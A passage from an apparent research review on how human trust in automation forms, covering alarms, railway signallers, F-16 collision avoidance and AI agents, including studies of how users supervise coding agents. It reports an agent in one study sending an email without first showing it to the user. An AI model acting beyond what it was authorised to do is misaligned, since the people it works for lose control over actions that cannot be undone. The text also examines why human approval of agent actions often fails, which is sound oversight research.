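$$\frac{r\,q_s\,w^s}{r\,q_s\,w^s + (1-r)\,q_f\,w^f}$$

The next table covers the case where all the alarm's errors are misses, the weights are equal and the operator notices every success. The last assumption is reasonable for an alarm that sounds when something is wrong.

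| Share of failures noticed | Trust in a 90% reliable alarm | Trust in a 70% reliable alarm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.12 |
| 20% | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.06 |

As operators notice fewer failures, they trust both alarms more and see less difference between them. An experimenter would find that workload raised trust and weakened the effect of the failure rate on it. The extra trust would all be learned trust, because the model doesn't make people trust an alarm more when they need it or feel busy.

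An operator may also discover a missed failure later, such as learning at the end of the shift that a pump has been overheating for three hours, and lose trust then. The pump may be ruined by that time, so they could well lose more trust than if they had seen the fault at once. A researcher who asked about trust just after the failure would record no effect.

Researchers could announce every failure on the screen in all conditions. If failures still lowered trust less under a heavy workload, missed failures could not be the reason. This would be better than asking operators which failures they noticed and analysing only those. That method would introduce a bias, because the operators who notice failures on a busy shift may be the ones who already distrusted the alarm enough to check it.

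### Whether any study separates the two

None of these studies cleanly separates an effect of failures on learned trust from an effect of workload on situational trust. Parasuraman and Riley warned in 1997 that it is difficult to predict when people will use automation, because trust, workload and risk interact and individuals differ widely. The later experiments support this for behaviour. For trust itself, Chien and colleagues came closest to a separation, finding that reliability and load had separate effects and did not detectably interact.

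Two factors can have separate effects on trust without involving different kinds of trust. For example, the number of failures and the damage each one does could both lower trust, with effects that add up, even though an operator would learn about both from experience. A comparison of four averages therefore can't distinguish learned from situational trust, which would take something like the persistence test.

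The timing of the questionnaires is a more basic problem. Chien and colleagues, Ranes and colleagues, and Correa-Jullian and colleagues all asked about trust after a session, trial or drive, so like Daly they could have missed a purely situational effect. The small rise in trust after the fast drone sessions was still there once the work had ended, so it looks more like learned trust than situational trust, unless the students were answering from memory. The analysis of the 16 drivers covered the time when they were busy, but it measured only what they did with the automation.

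## Trust in systems in everyday use, from railway control to AI agents

Studies of automation at work show how people treat a system when they know it well and its failures have serious consequences. Workers may have used the same system for years and seen it perform both well and badly, and its mistakes can delay trains or kill pilots. Most participants in experiments use an automated system for only an hour or two and lose little if it fails.

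Such studies rarely show why trust changed. In a working control room, researchers don't control the failure rate or the task load, and the two can rise together. A storm might flood an alarm's sensors and also double the operators' work. If the operators then ignored the alarm, an observer couldn't tell whether they had learned that it fails in storms or were just too busy to respond. People who distrust a system may also stop using it, leaving researchers to study only those who like it.

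### Railway signallers

Many British railway signallers work with Automated Route Setting, a system that sets each train's route from the timetable and decides which train goes first when some run late. The system doesn't show which route it will set next. Signallers who expect a bad decision can set the route before the system does, or turn the automation off, either for a stretch of track or completely.

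In a 2018 study, researchers observed 21 signallers in four control centres, all with at least five years' experience of the system. Three took part twice, making 24 observations of 90 minutes each. Every five seconds, the observer recorded whether the signaller was monitoring, intervening, planning, communicating, or doing something unrelated to signalling ("quiet time"). The signallers also rated 19 statements about qualities of the system such as reliability, competence and predictability, about how well they understood it, and about whether they trusted it overall.

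On average, signallers spent 48% of the time only monitoring, 22% in quiet time and 9% intervening. Individuals varied widely, intervening for between 1% and 19% of the time. The researchers observed each workstation three times at the same time of day, with almost the same trains, so they concluded that the differences came mainly from the individual. One signaller does not fit this conclusion well, because he intervened far more on one day than on another at the same workstation, although it was reportedly running smoothly both times.

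The researchers compared each signaller with others at the same workstation, to allow for differences between workstations. The eight who intervened relatively little reported more overall trust than the five who intervened a lot. The eight also said they better understood how the system worked and why it made its decisions, and they rated it as more predictable and reliable. The two groups' ratings of its competence did not differ significantly. Time spent monitoring was not significantly related to any of the ratings.

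The researchers compared 19 ratings across three kinds of behaviour, for a total of 57 comparisons. Chance alone would make about three of these significant, but nine were. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain all nine, though a few enthusiastic or disgruntled signallers could have shifted several ratings at once.

The researchers suggest that understanding may matter more than reliability or competence in real safety-critical systems, and that trust in such systems may be "fundamentally distinct" from trust in the laboratory. The study can't support such a strong conclusion because all the signallers used the same system. Its actual reliability varied little between them, so it could not explain why some trusted the system more than others. Laboratory experiments find large effects of reliability because experimenters vary it.

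The finding about understanding is also less clear because the questionnaire asked signallers whether they understood the system but didn't test them. Those who intervened little were also more likely to agree that the system gives explicit information about its intended actions, even though it doesn't show which route it will set. Some of their answers may therefore reflect a generally good opinion of the system. Still, understanding would plausibly reduce interventions, since a signaller who can predict the automation knows when to leave it alone.

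The researchers chose workstations with similar demands, so the study did not test workload. But it shows why workload is hard to study in real use. The signallers agreed that the system performed well in normal running but strongly disagreed that it did so during disruption, when they need the most help.

The researchers suggest that signallers learn which situations the automation can handle and take over in the others. Such a signaller would trust the system less as soon as disruption began and more as soon as it ended. The persistence test would classify this change as situational because it ends with the disruption. But the change would come from what the signaller learned years ago about how the system copes with late trains, and workload might have played no part.

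Each signaller completed the questionnaire only once, so the study provides no evidence about how their trust developed. Researchers could find out by surveying the same signallers before, during and after a disruption, and by including some busy periods in which the automation coped well.

### Fighter pilots and a system that rarely acts

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes control of an F-16 fighter when it calculates that the aircraft is about to hit the ground. False alarms were a concern even before pilots used it widely. *Trust-based analysis* of the system began with test pilots. Their trust depended on the system's false alarm rate, performance and transparency, and on how familiar they were with the manoeuvre they were flying.

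For *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed US Air Force F-16 pilots during the first year of a field study. They used methods based on grounded theory, developing their categories from the interviews instead of starting with a hypothesis. The pilots generally accepted Auto-GCAS, and the researchers judged their trust in it to be appropriate. That trust reflected a healthy scepticism and the system's record, including the lives it had saved.

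Pilots tended to blame the system's faults on hardware problems. As with the unplugged sensor in the control room, a fault that pilots blame on a broken part need not lower their trust for long. Their trust may be well calibrated if the hardware was at fault, but it would be misplaced if they were excusing a flaw in the software.

In a separate survey of 142 Air Force pilots, only about 12% reported that the system had ever activated while they were flying. The others could learn from ordinary flights that it didn't interfere when it wasn't needed, but not that it would save them. Their trust that it would save them was therefore still initial learned trust, even if they had flown with the system for months.

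Pilots can hear about a rescue they did not witness. Wright-Patterson AFB's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* mentions press coverage of the first F-16 that the system saved, in Syria. A model that counts only the successes and failures a pilot has personally seen would omit such an event, although it may be the pilot's best evidence.

Ho and colleagues also found that a display cue for anticipating activations could change how pilots fly. If pilots used the cue to avoid activations, they would see even fewer of them, and the system's record would depend partly on how pilots responded to its display. Interviews can reveal possibilities like this that an experimenter might not have thought to test. They are weaker evidence about what caused a pilot's trust to change, because people can be wrong about their own reasons. The survey linked trust to both learned and situational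 factors, but answers collected at one time can't show whether a change in workload would change trust.

### AI agents and errors that look plausible

An AI agent uses a language model to carry out tasks by taking actions, such as running code or sending emails. A person supervising one has to decide what to hand over and when to step in, as with automatic signalling. But an agent can attempt a much wider range of tasks, and its mistakes can look like competent work.

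*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tests whether taking part in an agent's work helps people judge it. The 248 participants supervised an agent in six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking a flight and paying off a credit card. The agent wrote a plan, then carried it out step by step. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plan, approve or correct each step, do both, or do neither.

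Participants also answered yes or no when asked if they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. Their trust counted as calibrated if they trusted a plan with the top quality rating or distrusted one with a lower rating. Three of the six original plans had flaws, so someone who trusted all six plans or none of them would be calibrated half the time.

Involving people could improve results by letting them correct the agent's mistakes, but it did not make their trust better calibrated. He and colleagues suggest that plausible plans misled people into trusting the agent when it was wrong. Unlike participants in many laboratory tasks, people who supervise an agent often have to judge for themselves whether it was right, so they can easily miss its failures.

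Involvement also increased cognitive load and reduced people's confidence in their decisions. Here, checking was itself extra work, whereas in most workload experiments the extra work comes from a separate task that competes with checking. People who check less therefore have less to do and may report a lower workload, even if workload has no effect on trust.

The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already old when the study appeared. Newer agents make fewer of these mistakes, but that does not mean people are better at recognising the ones that remain.

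Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, found that a newer agent's errors could also be hard to spot. In a laboratory study, they asked 20 professionals at a technology company to think aloud while using a coding agent. Participants had 30 minutes for a data-science exercise that the company had previously given to job applicants, who had several days to do it without AI. The researchers did not vary the agent, the task or the time limit.

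Participants had to build a model that predicts which employees will leave, using data that didn't record who had left. Without intervention, the agent made up the missing outcome from some of the data and then used the same data to predict it. The resulting model appeared more than 90% accurate, but this was not evidence that it could predict who would leave. Of the 15 participants who submitted a trained model, 11 submitted one with this error. None of the 11 noticed it, although four were experts by the study's measure.

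Participants who had reported more trust in AI beforehand were more confident in their results (ρ = 0.68), but their results were not clearly better. They also tended to report lower cognitive load, though the evidence for this was weak (p = 0.087). The more trusting participants also tended to have more expertise, which might have made the work easier.

### Delegating without trust

Participants in Ma and colleagues' study had 30 minutes, which forced them to choose between finishing the work and understanding it. Those who stayed more involved understood their work better (ρ = 0.73) but finished less of it (ρ = −0.59). Since everyone had the same time limit, the study can't show how much of the delegation was due to time pressure. A second group with a whole day to work would have helped measure this.

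The participant with the lowest trust score in the study, a designer with little expertise in data science, said, "I feel uncomfortable asking AI to do it. But I need to." In Gao and Lee's terms, the designer's trust in the agent was low, but their self-confidence was even lower. An observer who saw only how much work the designer handed over would probably have overestimated their trust.

People's descriptions of how they delegate can also be misleading. The 12 participants with less expertise said they usually stayed more involved than they did in the study, by an average of about one point on a five-point scale. For the eight experts, the average difference was close to zero. Some participants may have described their normal work accurately but behaved differently on an unfamiliar task. Either way, researchers need to observe delegation as well as ask about it.

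How much people trust an agent also depends on the task. In the controlled experiment in *Assistant or Actor?*, 20 computer science students used OpenClaw, an agent that can work with files and send messages, for five tasks. They gave ratings from 1 to 5 after each task.

| Task | Perceived success | Trust | Wanting the agent to ask before acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
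| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without showing it to them first. The researchers conclude that the students minded the unauthorised action, not the quality of the output. The complaints support this, but the email task also had the lowest rating for success, so disappointment with the result could explain part of the drop in trust.

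The researchers think trust dropped because the task combined an action the student couldn't undo with a result another person would see. They also classed the submission check as irreversible, yet trust in that task was much higher, possibly because the agent only gave advice about the assignment and left the student to act on it. The tasks differed in too many ways for the experiment to isolate the cause.

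If the students did the tasks in the order listed, their trust recovered on the next task, comparing internships. That looks like a situational effect, but this task didn't require the agent to send anything, so students could have trusted its advice again while still distrusting it with email. A second email task would have shown whether they had learned something lasting about the agent. The experiment did not vary workload, and the students' ratings of how much supervision the agent needed did not differ significantly between tasks.

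### Records of how people supervise a coding agent

Companies that run AI agents can see how large numbers of people use them over months. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses the use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time of the study, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default, but users could choose to approve all actions automatically. They could also interrupt the agent while it worked.

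People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. (A turn is the stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping.)

Automatic approvals and interruptions both rise as users gain experience. Anthropic's explanation is that someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one without interrupting, while someone who approves everything automatically has to interrupt to stop a bad one. This explains the pattern better than reading more approvals as more trust and more interruptions as less. Experienced users may therefore be supervising differently, and the records don't show that they supervise less overall. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to give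 the agent missing technical information or correct it.

Anthropic says the gradual rise in automatic approval suggests that trust accumulates steadily. That would be dynamic learned trust, but the records don't measure trust, and the rise could have other causes. Approving every action takes time, so users may stop doing it when they are busy. Improvements to the agent may make checking less necessary. Users may also give it different work, or take a while to find the setting they would have preferred from the start.

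The rise could occur even if no one changed their behaviour. Suppose that 20 of 100 new users always approve automatically and 80 never do. If 18 of the 20 and 27 of the 80 are still using the agent after 750 sessions, the share of users who approve automatically will have doubled to 40%. These numbers are invented, but people who find an agent tiresome to supervise seem likely to use it less.

Following individual users would help to separate the explanations:

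| Explanation | What to look for in the records |
|---|---|
| Learned trust | The user checks less after a run of good results and more after a bad one |
| Heavier workload | The user checks less on busy days and goes back to checking on quiet ones |
| Better system | People who start with a new version check less than people who started with the old one |
| Different people | The average changes, but most individuals do not |

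When developers built their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, although complex tasks may also come from more experienced users.

Evidence about the system is harder to interpret. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, while the typical turn stayed at around 45 seconds. The rise was smooth, without jumps when new models came out, so better models are probably not the only cause. But Anthropic also improved the product around the models every day, which could produce a smooth rise.

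Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Over that period, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, and the estimated value of the average session's work rose by 27%. Someone who gained experience over those months was also using a changing product for a changing mix of tasks, so a rise in automatic approval could reflect any of these changes.

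The agent also took more actions per instruction when the user seemed to know the task better, with about five for novices and 12 for experts. After Anthropic adjusted for the type and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each step up a five-point scale of expertise went with 9% more actions. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that makes about 1.4 times as many actions ($1.09^4$), compared with 2.4 times before the adjustment. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from differences in the work and the circumstances. The rest need not reflect trust, because experts may give instructions that cover more work.

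### Approving one prompt after another

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. The company presents the 97% as a sign that many people click without thinking. The figure alone is weak evidence of this, because a perfectly careful user would approve 98% of requests if only 2% were bad.

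The same article describes a more informative experiment. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study and, at some point in each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was defending its August 2026 decision to replace these requests with automatic checks by default on several of its plans, but the low overall refusal rate is hard to dismiss.

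The fall from 17% to 5% resembles the complacency that researchers found in flight simulators, and learned trust and fatigue could both have contributed to it. Fifty harmless requests are evidence that the next one will be harmless too, so testers may have learned to trust the agent. In the Beta model, a tester who starts with $\alpha = 8$ and $\beta = 2$ and counts each harmless request as one success would go from a trust of 0.80 to 58/60, or 0.97. But reading 50 requests is also tiring, and a tired tester might approve a command without any change in what they believe about the agent.

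A break could help distinguish these explanations. If testers get better at catching dangerous commands after half an hour's rest, with no new evidence about the agent, tiredness was probably part of the problem. If they don't, learned trust or habit is more likely.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who reached 50 requests before seeing it may have been the ones who clicked fastest and read least. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and may have taken less care than people who were.

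### What researchers have tested with AI agents

Research on AI agents now directly supports some findings about older automation, though the support often comes from a single study. People can rely on an agent they don't trust, as the reluctant designer did. They trust the same agent more for some tasks than for others, which fits Lee and See's idea of functional specificity. They also seem to get worse at catching rare dangers as they approve more routine actions.

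It is still mostly an assumption that the central findings about failures apply to agents. None of these studies varied an agent's failure rate and tracked people's trust as they saw it succeed and fail, so they can't show whether one failure outweighs several successes or how quickly trust in an agent recovers. They also didn't test how workload affects trust in agents, because none of them gave some people more to do while keeping the agent's performance the same.

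Research on long periods of use is also scarce. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, reviewed 133 studies, published between 2007 and 2024, of people working with automated agents of many kinds. Most were about how people and agents divide and coordinate their work, and few looked at how teams develop over the long term.

Results from older systems may not carry over unchanged to AI agents, because an agent's success depends partly on its user, while a pump alarm's failure rate doesn't depend much on who is listening to it. In the records of coding sessions, Anthropic found clear evidence of success in 15% of sessions with apparent novices and in 28% to 33% of those with more knowledgeable users. Two people could therefore trust the same agent to different degrees, and both could be well calibrated for the work they give it.

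AI agents also change more often than most industrial equipment. A user may remember ten failures from a version that the company has since replaced, and their learned trust would then be too low for the current one. Researchers could test how people handle this by replacing an agent with a better version partway through a study and telling only half the participants.
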